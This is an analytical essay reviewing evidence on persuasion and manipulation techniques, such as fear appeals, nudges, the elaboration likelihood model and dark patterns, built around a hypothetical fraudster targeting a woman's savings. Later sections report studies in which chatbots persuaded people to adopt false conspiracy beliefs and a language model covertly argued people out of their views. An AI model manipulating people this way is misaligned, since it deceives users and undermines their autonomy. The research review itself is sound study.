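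Frightening messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. They also worked better when they recommended a single act, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a habit, such as exercise. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear backfired. But researchers measured people's fear in only 71 of the 248 samples, so it's less clear how much of the effect came from fear itself. Some of it may have come from the information about the danger.

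The individual samples vary far more than the average suggests. In one study from 1974, a frightening message about a fictional drug had a d of 1.66, while messages about marijuana had a d of −0.17 among users and −0.05 among non-users. Perhaps the warning about the fictional drug worked better because people had no experience to set against it. If so, Maria's caller chose a poor subject for his scare, because she has used her bank for years. In another study, a threatening message had no effect without an efficacy statement (−0.01) and a large effect with one (0.81).

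Fear also seems to change opinions more than actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and concluded that fear affected people's attitudes and how they processed information more than it affected their intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in uptake between a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal and one without.

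### Anchoring, framing and repetition

In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues published the first Many Labs project, in which researchers repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments on 36 samples with more than 6,000 people in total. Anchoring was one of the effects that replicated most clearly. Participants estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after reading a number that was far too low or far too high. Their estimates shifted towards that number in all four versions of the test, with an effect size (d) above 1 each time. Most participants presumably had little idea of the answer and nothing to lose by getting it wrong, and personal stakes can change how people respond to a persuasion technique.

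Many Labs also repeated a framing problem about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Participants choose between a programme with a guaranteed result and a gamble with the same average result. More people choose the guaranteed option when the results are described as lives saved than when they are described as deaths. The effect size (d) was about 0.6, roughly half that of the original experiment.

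This doesn't mean a persuader can count on framing. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 165 comparisons between messages stressing the benefits of acting and messages stressing the drawbacks of not acting. Across 50,780 participants, the average difference was a correlation (r) of 0.016, which converts to a d of roughly 0.03. The disease problem gives people two options of equal value and little to go on except the wording, but someone deciding whether to use sunscreen or move their savings usually has other reasons to consider.

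Repetition makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory-truth effect. In a typical experiment, people rate the truth of a list of statements, some of which they have seen before. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues found an effect size (d) of about 0.4 to 0.5. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed that the effect can occur even when people know enough to recognise a statement as false. In a 2021 study, Hassan and Barber showed people statements up to 27 times. The second exposure raised belief the most, and later ones added less and less. A caller who tells Maria three times that the fund is safe may make the claim sound a little more plausible, but these experiments measured ratings of truth and didn't test whether repetition makes people more likely to act, for example by signing a contract.

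### Social proof

In 2008 Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius reported an experiment with cards in hotel bathrooms. About 35% of guests reused their towels when a card asked them to for the sake of the environment, and about 44% did when the card said that most guests reused theirs. In a second experiment, a card that referred to previous guests in the same room worked even better.

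Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter tried the method in German hotels in 2014 and found no advantage for the cards about other guests. A single experiment of that size can easily miss a small effect, so the apparent failure to replicate was not conclusive. Two years later, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined seven towel studies and found that the data were 37 times more likely if the social message had an effect than if it had none.

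Health messages have a weaker record. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies of messages that told people how others behave. It found a small positive effect, but after a correction for publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than unsuccessful ones, the evidence moderately favoured no effect on average. No type of message, delivery method, area of health or group of people reliably did better than the rest.

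The British letter that told late taxpayers they were in a small minority did better, raising the share who paid within 23 days by about 5 percentage points. But unlike Maria, who has no obligation to buy the caller's fund, these taxpayers already owed the money and knew the tax authority could pursue them. Social proof may have prompted them to do something they expected to do anyway.

### Fatigue

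The best-known theory of fatigue and self-control is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. In a 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, hungry students who had to eat radishes and resist chocolates gave up on an unsolvable puzzle sooner than students who could eat the chocolates. If the theory is right, a manipulator could tire someone out before making a request.

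In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests of the theory and found an effect of d = 0.62. In 2016 he helped lead a much stricter test, in which 23 laboratories followed the same plan, fixed in advance, with 2,141 participants. In a task meant to tire them, participants responded to words containing the letter e, with some awkward exceptions. Their later performance barely suffered (d = 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero).

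Defenders of the theory objected that the task might not have been tiring enough. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked on ego depletion with Baumeister, then organised a test with procedures that specialists in the theory had helped choose. In 2021 she and her colleagues reported a d of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. A third project, by Junhua Dang and colleagues, found a small but statistically significant effect of about 0.10 in 12 laboratories. The estimates from the three projects are between a fifteenth and a sixth of the original one.

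These experiments all used short laboratory tasks, so they don't show what would happen if a caller kept Maria on the phone for three hours, or rang every evening for a month until agreeing seemed easier than refusing again. Such nagging makes refusing more unpleasant, which could work even if self-control never runs down.

### Identity

Geoffrey Cohen reported in 2003 that liberal and conservative students judged a welfare policy largely by which party supported it. They tended to support a policy their own party backed whether its benefits were generous or meagre, and they denied that the party's position had influenced them. This is close to what a manipulator would want, because the students relied on the party label when they should have relied on the policy's content.

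Larger experiments have shown that a party label doesn't stop people from responding to arguments. In 2023 Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand published a study of 4,531 Americans and 24 policy issues. Participants moved towards their party leader's position when they learned it. But arguments for the other side persuaded them about as much as they persuaded people who hadn't been told the leader's position. An appeal to identity and ordinary arguments can therefore influence the same person in opposite directions.

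Moral reframing uses identity more subtly, by arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2013 that American conservatives supported environmental protection more after a message about purity and contamination than after one about harm. In 2023 Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer found, in two experiments with 4,138 people in total, that conservatives and moderates supported an economically progressive candidate more when the candidate spoke of patriotism and family. Such messages may be manipulative or sincere, since a candidate can really support the policy and hold the values.

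The wider evidence on fitting messages to a group is less impressive. O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed 67 comparisons between messages adapted to an audience's cultural values and messages that weren't. The adapted messages did slightly better on average (r = 0.07), but would probably do worse in some settings.

### The dispute over nudges

A nudge changes what people do by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or significantly changing its price. Examples include reminders, simpler forms, messages about what others do, and defaults that apply unless people opt out. Many nudges rely on biases or social proof, so the dispute over nudges is also about how well exploiting them works outside the laboratory. Dark patterns, interfaces designed to steer users against their wishes, use some of the same techniques.

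Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They reported an average effect size of d = 0.45, which became 0.43 in later analyses of the data. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, such as by setting a default, had larger effects than nudges that only changed how the options were described. Mertens and colleagues judged the literature's bias towards positive results to be moderate.

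Other researchers thought publication bias was severe. It does the most damage when studies are small, because a small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large. Suppose a nudge really raises sign-ups by 1 point, and 20 teams test it in small studies. A few teams get 7 or 8 points by luck and publish, while the rest get unremarkable results and don't. Anyone who averages the published studies will conclude that the nudge raises sign-ups by 7 points or more.

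Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over several models of publication bias. The estimated average effect of nudging (d) fell from 0.43 to 0.04. It fell from 0.25 to zero for nudges that provide information, and from 0.58 to 0.12 for those that change the structure of a choice, where the evidence didn't settle whether any effect remained. The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its results, because the data were about equally likely overall with and without an average effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, they found weak evidence for an effect (d = 0.11).

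Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got d values of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They also pointed out that effects vary enormously between studies. If the bias is severe, the average effect is 0.08 and 95% of effects lie within 1.00 of it, so a particular nudge could help a great deal, do nothing or cause harm. They expected defaults to work more consistently than other nudges.

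Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that nudges don't work. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction methods assume that true effects follow a bell curve, so when they estimate a centre near zero, they imply that many negative results went unpublished. But the published record would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations.

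This is a good reason not to treat the corrected average as proof that every nudge fails. Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects alone average between 0.26 and 0.44, depending on the model. This is less informative than it sounds, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, and someone choosing a nudge for a new setting doesn't know in advance which half it will fall in.

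Even the large effects can be misleading. The largest estimate in the data, a d of 3.08, comes from a study of a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everyone who finished their main course had eaten the amount served, so the scores hardly varied, and dividing by that small variation produced a huge d. The effect on calories eaten in the whole meal was about 0.80. The blog Data Colada objects more broadly that averages over such different studies are meaningless, with or without a correction.

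### Government trials and academic trials

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) avoided some of these problems by using the full records of two American nudge units, teams that test behavioural ideas for government. The records included every trial, successful or not, and 87% of the trials had never appeared in a paper. The paper compared these trials with a sample of nudge experiments from academic journals.

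| | Academic journals | Government nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Typical number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share who took the desired action without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 pp | 1.4 pp |

The typical academic experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points, while the typical government trial could detect effects as small as 0.8. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials without a significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. In the 2020 working paper, they concluded that publication bias could explain the entire gap between academic and government results. In the later version, published in *Econometrica*, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between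 the nudges. For example, academic studies used more face-to-face contact, and government units relied more on letters and emails.

*Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a later Data Colada post, argues that the academic average of 8.7 points is meaningless because it combines results that can't be compared. This criticism applies less to the government figure of 1.4 points, which comes from a complete set of fairly similar trials, but that figure also averages over very different aims, from retirement saving to house repairs. Almost none of the government trials tested defaults, so their average probably understates what nudges can do.

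An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worth having. A letter that costs almost nothing and goes to a million people will get 14,000 more of them to act. The same effect would help a swindler with a million addresses, but it would make little difference to one who has to persuade Maria by phone.

### Why the next setting matters more than the average

*Enhancing goals of care discussions* reviewed nudges that prompt clinicians to ask seriously ill patients what they want from their treatment. On average, the nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by 4.17, but the prediction interval ran from 0.37 to 46.74. A value below 1 means that the nudge made the conversation less likely.

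Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have this conversation without a nudge. The average effect would raise the share to about 32%, and the confidence interval for that average runs from about 24% to 41%. But the prediction interval for the next hospital runs from 4% to 84%, so a nudge that roughly triples the number of conversations on average could reduce it at a particular hospital.

O'Keefe and Hoeken used 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants to calculate prediction intervals for 30 choices that people make when they write persuasive messages, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The median of the 30 average effects was an r of about 0.10, or a d of 0.2. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included zero, so the option that works better on average could easily do worse in a new study. The table gives some of the results.

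| Choice | Studies | Average r | Prediction interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message adapted to the audience's culture | 67 | 0.07 | −0.22 to 0.36 |
| Strong rather than weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Humour | 58 | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Reminding people that they are free to refuse | 42 | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.35 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
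| Confusing people briefly, then giving a reason to agree | 14 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

The two choices whose intervals stay above zero are very different. Adding evidence gives people more reasons, while the confusion technique, known as disrupt-then-reframe, is clearly closer to manipulation. For example, a seller might give a price in pennies and then add that it's a bargain. This technique has the highest average in the set, but that result comes from only 14 studies with 1,106 people.

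O'Keefe and Hoeken also asked whether the choices become dependable once conditions such as the type of audience or the medium are specified. They found hardly any improvement. With one condition specified, 97% of the intervals still included both positive and negative values, and with two, 99% did. Knowing that Maria is a woman reading a printed brochure wouldn't have helped the caller much in predicting whether a story would persuade her more than a list of facts.

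These figures compare one version of a message with another, so they don't show how persuasive either version is compared with no message. They don't prove that persuasion rarely works, because two messages may both be very effective and differ by almost nothing. They do undermine the idea that a manipulator can consult a list of techniques and pick the one that research has shown to be strongest.

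The behavioural literature as a whole shows a similar pattern. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, whose abstract appeared in New Economics Papers (2025), pooled existing meta-analyses and corrected them for publication bias. The average effect was 0.063, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.129, about twice the average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, close to a third are negative.

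### Testing many messages at once

A persuader can try many messages in the same setting rather than rely on past averages. Researchers do this in a megastudy, randomly assigning a very large group of people to many treatments and comparing the results. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes for encouraging exercise on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, during the four weeks they ran. The best one offered a small reward for coming back after a missed workout. Judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

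Milkman and colleagues later sent 22 kinds of text message about flu vaccination to almost 690,000 pharmacy customers. On average, the messages raised the vaccination rate by 2 percentage points. Vaccination rose most among customers who were told twice that a vaccine was waiting for them, and neither experts nor members of the public had predicted this.

Professionals in political persuasion do little better. In a 2024 study, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues tested 172 campaign messages on 21 issues and asked political practitioners to guess which would be more persuasive. They did barely better than chance. Experts can learn how large effects usually are, though. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of the government trials, the median forecast was 4 points, almost three times the real figure, but the median among nudge practitioners was 1.95. Estimating the typical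 effect in a familiar field seems much easier than predicting which message will be most persuasive.

A manipulator with one attempt can't count on success, because he can't tell in advance which technique will work in this setting, the average effect is small, and some techniques will backfire. One who can try many messages and measure the results can benefit from this variation, because the best of a varied set can be much better than the average.

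Suppose a sender has 20 messages whose true effects on sign-ups average 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If he picks one at random, he can expect a gain of 1.4 points, with about a one in four chance of picking one that reduces sign-ups. If he could measure all 20 perfectly and use the best, he could expect about 5.1 points. Real measurements are noisy, so the message that tests best may not be the best one. If he tested each message on 350 people, or 7,000 in all, he could expect about 4 points from the winner, almost three times what he would get by picking at random. If the true effects hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, even perfect testing would raise his expected gain only to about 1.8 points.

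American election campaigns already work this way. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ben Tappin and colleagues analysed 146 experiments in which campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements varied in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of persuasive advertising predicted little of the variation. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that testing makes campaign spending more effective, mainly for campaigns rich enough to show the winning advertisements to large audiences.

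Testing has limits, too. A message that wins one test can lose its advantage when the audience or the subject changes, so the sender has to keep testing. He also needs a result he can observe quickly, such as a click or a payment. And a test on 7,000 people finds the message that works best on average, which may not be the one that would work on Maria.

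## How personal stakes change what persuades

A message that persuades best in a test on thousands of people can still fail with someone who has more to lose than they do. Psychologists use the term "personal involvement" for how much an issue or choice matters to the person deciding. Two theories from around 1980 predict that a persuasion technique that works on someone when little is at stake can stop working on the same person when the stakes are high.

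In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, elaboration is the thinking a person does about the content of a message. People who are willing and able to do a lot of it take the central route, where good arguments persuade them and bad ones put them off. Others take the peripheral route and form an opinion from cues, such as the speaker's expertise or good looks, without examining the arguments. Personal stakes make people more willing to think, but distraction or an unfamiliar subject can leave them unable to.

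Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes weighing a message's content from applying rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right", but allows people to do both at once. In one experiment, Chaiken (1980) gave people either one argument from a likeable speaker or five from an unlikeable one. People with little involvement changed their minds more after the single argument, while highly involved people changed slightly more after the five. The highly involved people may have weighed the arguments, or they may just have noticed that there were a lot of them.

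### The comprehensive-exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, avoided this ambiguity by keeping the number of arguments at eight and varying their quality. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor wanted advice on policy, and asked them to rate recordings for possible broadcast on campus radio. Every student heard the same man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

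- **Involvement:** Half the students read that the changes would start the following year, and half that they would start in ten years, when the students would be long gone.
- **Argument quality:** The strong arguments used data, such as evidence that exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak ones relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who took an exam like this and now had a prestigious academic job.
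- **Expertise:** The recording was supposedly based on a report by either a national commission under a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school.

This made eight groups of about 18 students. Afterwards the students rated the exam on several scales, which the researchers combined into one score. A score of zero is the average for all the students, and a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. About two years later, 18 other students gave their opinions without hearing any message and averaged −0.18.

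| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, from the high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, from the commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, from the high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam might affect them, students who heard strong arguments scored 1.1 higher on average than those who heard weak ones, and the commission's name added 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, strong arguments added 0.3 and the commission's name added 0.7. The differences of 0.1 and 0.3 could have been due to chance.

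The evidence for the effect of expertise is weaker than the table suggests. The change in its influence between the two conditions was only narrowly statistically significant. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about next year's exam were significantly more favourable than students who had heard nothing. In the ten-year condition, the commission clearly did better than the high-school class, but it's less clear that it persuaded anyone. Part of the gap may have come from students rejecting advice from teenagers.

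Students who remembered more of the arguments weren't more likely to agree with them, which is further evidence that retention isn't a necessary step in McGuire's chain. Their opinion of the arguments seems to have mattered more than how many they could recall. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern for purchases in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, with sports celebrities as the cue.

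### How the finding has held up

Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled 38 studies and concluded that researchers had used "involvement" to mean three different things. Outcome-relevant involvement concerns something a person hopes to get soon, such as a degree. Value-relevant involvement concerns values a person already holds, as in a dispute about abortion. Impression-relevant involvement arises when people expect others to hear their opinion and judge them by it. The table shows how much more or less a message persuaded highly involved people than less involved ones, as a standardised effect size (d).

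| Kind of involvement | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-relevant | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Value-relevant | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Impression-relevant | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Higher stakes made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, as predicted, only when the issue affected outcomes people cared about (outcome-relevant involvement). People whose values were at stake resisted both kinds of argument, though they resisted strong ones less.

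Even the outcome-relevant result came mainly from Petty, Cacioppo and researchers close to them. In other teams' studies, the average effect of involvement didn't differ from zero for either strong or weak arguments. Johnson and Eagly found no sign that Petty and Cacioppo's group had used a bigger contrast between strong and weak arguments. They suggested that the group might have made the stakes feel more real to participants, or might have been less willing to publish weak results, but they couldn't test either explanation properly. They also said they hadn't set out to test the elaboration likelihood model, whose main prediction is that argument quality matters more when people think harder. A later meta-analysis of 134 effects, by Christopher Carpenter in 2015, broadly confirmed this prediction, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

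In a related experiment from 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris compared people who enjoy thinking with people who don't, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The strength of the arguments made more difference to support for the comprehensive exam among students who enjoy thinking, according to Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 2,365 people in *Many Labs 3*. Participants found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones (d of roughly 0.4), but the gap wasn't reliably larger among people who enjoy thinking. FORRT's replication database classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*.

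Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication's design had limitations. In 2017 Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu compared that design with a revised one and found the original pattern only with the revised one. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 1,219 people in nine places (*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, 2017). The revised design produced the predicted pattern again, but the effect was much smaller, accounting for less than 2.5% of the variation in people's responses. The researchers couldn't confirm that the revised design worked better than the old one. The effect of need for cognition is therefore probably real but small. These replications compared personalities rather than stakes, so they are only indirect evidence about how Maria would respond to a bigger decision.

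### One process or two

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argues that there is only one route to persuasion. In his account, called the unimodel, people always reason from evidence to a conclusion, and a cue such as an expert's recommendation is just another piece of evidence. Maria might reason that funds with a good ten-year record are usually safe and that this fund has one. She would be making an inference of the same form if she reasoned that funds recommended by experts are usually safe and that an expert recommends this one.

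Kruglanski attributes the usual results to how researchers present the material. In a typical experiment the cue is a short phrase and the arguments are long, so people who don't want to make an effort use the cue. He and Erik Thompson reversed this in experiments reported in 1999. A long description of the source's expertise had more influence on highly involved people, and short, simple arguments influenced people with little involvement. If the unimodel is right, claims of expertise can still persuade Maria when the stakes are higher. She becomes less likely to accept a job title at face value, but more likely to read a forged list of qualifications to the end.

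Another objection is that the elaboration likelihood model can explain almost any result. It allows the same feature to act as a cue, serve as an argument, bias people's thinking or change how much they think. For example, Petty, Cacioppo and Martin Heesacker found that rhetorical questions made people with little involvement think more about a message but disrupted the thinking of highly involved people. If a source's expertise mattered when stakes were high, a defender of the model could say it had served as an argument. To test the model fairly, researchers have to specify in advance how much people will think and which role the feature will play.

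The meaning of "strong" is also a problem. Petty and colleagues classed arguments as strong if they had produced mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test, so it's not very surprising that people who think more about those arguments like the proposal more. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, argued that the label mixes how convincing an argument is with how attractive its content is. A caller's promise of a 12% return may count as a strong argument because Maria would love that return, even if he has given her no reason to expect it.

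### Which levers close as the stakes rise

Cues that have nothing to do with the decision seem to lose the most influence when the stakes are personal. In the two experiments in *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects*, observers watched a conversation between two people, one of whom was more visually prominent. Less involved observers gave superficial judgements, while highly involved ones responded to the arguments regardless of who was more prominent. A likeable voice should therefore help Maria's caller less when he asks for all her savings than when he asks for ten pounds.

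A manipulator can also change how much seems to be at stake. Petty and colleagues did this by changing a date. The caller could describe the transfer as a small trial that Maria can reverse at any time, so that she doesn't think it worth an evening's research. Petty and colleagues also suggested that people think less about a message when they share the job of evaluating it, which fits Cheng's point that extra checkers can leave the work to each other.

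Maria has a reason to think carefully because everything she owns is at risk. But if she doesn't know enough to tell a sound fund from a bad one, she may still have to rely on the caller's credentials.

Even careful thought mostly tests whether a conclusion follows from what someone has been told. The students in the 1981 experiment had no way of checking whether exams had raised scores elsewhere, and those statistics most persuaded the students with the most reason to think. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans and found that chatbots can persuade people to adopt false beliefs as well as to abandon them. Omissions are just as hard to detect by thinking. Maria could spend all night on the caller's five true facts about the fund without discovering the withdrawal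 fee, and a chatbot can produce facts faster than she can check them.

The effect of higher stakes on premise 2 depends on the manipulator's mix of cues and arguments, and on how good the arguments are. In the earlier example, 20 independent levers gave him a 64% chance of success. Suppose twelve of them are cues and eight are arguments. If higher stakes cut the success rate of each cue to 1% and leave each argument at 5%, his overall chance falls to 41%. But if his arguments are false but well made, Maria's extra attention might double their success rate to 10%, which would bring his overall chance back up to 62%.

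### Arguing back against a machine

A conversation could make people think harder than a written message does, because they have to respond. Argyle et al. (2025) tested this with political messages written by AI. Every version changed people's attitudes, but interacting with the AI persuaded them little more than reading a single generic message. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) treats the result as a problem for the elaboration likelihood model, but it is one only if the interaction made people think more and their thoughts favored the message.

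People in a conversation can also argue back. Psychologists call coming up with objections counterarguing, and careful listeners do a lot of it when they hear a weak argument. Tomaino and S. Jung tested whether people do less of it with a machine, in experiments published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and described in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026). Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade each person of the opposite of their initial view. People who thought they were talking to AI argued less and changed their minds more.

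Tomaino argues that people see little point in trying to persuade a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in its programming. Since the two groups differed only in what they believed about their partner, that belief must have caused both changes. It's harder to establish that people were more persuaded because they argued less. The best time to exercise is also a low-stakes topic, so Maria might argue much more with a chatbot that was trying to get her savings.

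Other research on AI labels has had mixed results. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people are more receptive to opposing views when they believe the views come from AI. The researchers' explanation, which differs from Tomaino's, is that people consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. But PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that a study of 955 people with conspiracy theories or other doubtful beliefs found no difference between an AI label and a human-expert label. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* likewise reports no effect from labels on written policy messages.

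The comparison with an expert may partly explain why Tomaino's result differs from the two null results. Tomaino's participants compared a machine with someone like themselves, whom they could hope to win over. An expert may seem as unlikely to give way as a machine, in which case people would argue equally little with both. Written messages also give people no one to argue with. These differences could reconcile the results, but nobody has established that they do.

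If Tomaino is right, a law that makes chatbots identify themselves could make some of them more persuasive. Urging people to argue back may not be enough to protect them. An MIT Sloan article describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who questioned a language model's answers to a business case. The more they challenged it, the harder it defended its original answer. The article recommends checking an AI's output outside the chat, which for Maria would mean looking up the fund with the financial regulator.

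## Manipulative interfaces and low-stakes purchases

A manipulator has his best chance with a single lever when the choice is small, the person isn't paying much attention, and he designs the page on which she makes it. Suppose Maria wants to watch one film and opens the sign-up page of a streaming service that offers a free month. The page uses four dark patterns to steer her into paying for more than she wants:

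- A box that adds a film magazine for £4 a month is already ticked (a pre-ticked option).
- The price after the free month, £12, appears only in small grey type at the bottom (a hidden cost).
- A clock counts down from ten minutes beside the words "3 places left", although the service has unlimited places and the clock restarts whenever the page reloads (false scarcity).
- Joining takes one click, but leaving requires a phone call during office hours (obstructed cancellation).

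Only the clock gives Maria a reason to join, and that reason is false. The small type hides a reason not to join. The ticked box works if she does nothing, and the phone call matters only after she has decided to leave.

Estimates of how common dark patterns are depend on where and how researchers look. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 (about 11%) of the sites, according to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022). The software looked for telling words, so it could miss tricks that rely on layout or colour. In 2020 Linda Di Geronimo and colleagues examined 240 popular mobile apps by hand and found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them, with an average of more than seven per app.

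*When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) surveyed cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors for permission to track them, on 14,000 leading web domains. Banners that offered only a button to agree had disappeared after regulators imposed large fines, but newer dark patterns had developed, and their prevalence varied by region.

### The data protection experiments

Companies' wide use of dark patterns is only indirect evidence that they work. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested them on large samples of American adults chosen to resemble the online population. In the first experiment, participants answered questions about privacy for ten minutes. They were then told, falsely, that the researchers had identified them and signed them up for a data protection plan with a monthly fee after a free trial. They could accept or decline the plan.

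The control group simply chose whether to accept the plan. In the mild condition, the options were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who chose the second had to select the statement "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history" to refuse. The aggressive condition began with the same two screens. People who still refused then faced up to three more screens of text, each with a ten-second countdown. A final prompt asked whether they were sure, and the researchers counted the answer "No, cancel" as accepting the plan.

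Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy agency in slides with the same title as the article.

| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit the survey as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Quit the survey | not reported | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Average feeling of freedom to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

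The mild design more than doubled acceptance and drove almost nobody away. The aggressive one won over more people, but one in nine left. Losses like this from failed attempts also limit Maria's caller. The worse mood in the aggressive condition came entirely from people who declined the plan. Strahilevitz concluded that mild dark patterns are the most insidious, because they sell a dubious product without alienating customers.

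The second experiment showed each of its 3,777 participants up to three of the patterns, in random combinations, to separate their effects. The most effective were hiding the price in small grey print, obstructing refusal, and asking a trick question. Telling people that 1,657 others had accepted the plan, or making them say they didn't care about their data, worked moderately well. A warning that only three trial memberships remained and that the offer would end in 60 seconds didn't raise acceptance. The patterns meant to persuade people were therefore less effective than those that hid the price or made it harder to refuse.

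The trick question was "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of those who saw it answered yes, which signed them up. Only half of them later said they had accepted the plan, so the other half apparently didn't know what they had agreed to.

At $8.99 a month, 19.8% accepted the offer, and at $38.99 a month, 17.3% did, a difference that could be due to chance. This may not show that dark patterns work just as well when more money is at stake, because the first month was free and 73.7% of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. People who expect to cancel have little reason to care about the later price. Strahilevitz thought that far fewer would actually cancel, which is why obstructed cancellation is valuable to a seller.

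The effect of dark patterns also varied with education. Among people with at most a high-school diploma, acceptance rose from 7.2% without dark patterns to 17.8% with them. Among people with a university degree, it rose from 17.8% to 22%. The increase was more than twice as large in the less educated group, but that group still accepted the plan less often than graduates did. In the first experiment, less educated people were more likely to accept under both the mild and the aggressive design. With controls for income and other characteristics, the difference remained only under the mild design.

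### Why defaults and friction don't need to change beliefs

The ticked box for the magazine is a default. Suppose 1,000 people reach the streaming page. Fifty want the magazine, 350 don't want it and read every box, and 600 click through without looking. Fifty people get the magazine if the box starts empty, and 650 get it if the box starts ticked. The ticked box adds 600 subscribers without changing anyone's opinion of the magazine, and most of those 600 have no opinion of it.

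Friction is extra effort that a designer attaches to one option. Maria may decide in her first week that the streaming service isn't worth having, and nothing on the site will change her mind. But if cancelling means half an hour on the phone, she has to choose each month between losing half an hour today and losing £12. Putting off the call can seem sensible every time, and after twelve months she has spent £144 on a service she didn't want.

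In McGuire's chain of persuasion, both methods skip comprehension, acceptance and retention, and go straight to the action. This makes them reliable but limits what a manipulator can do with them. For example, a ticked box can enrol Maria in a political party but can't make her agree with it.

### Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers

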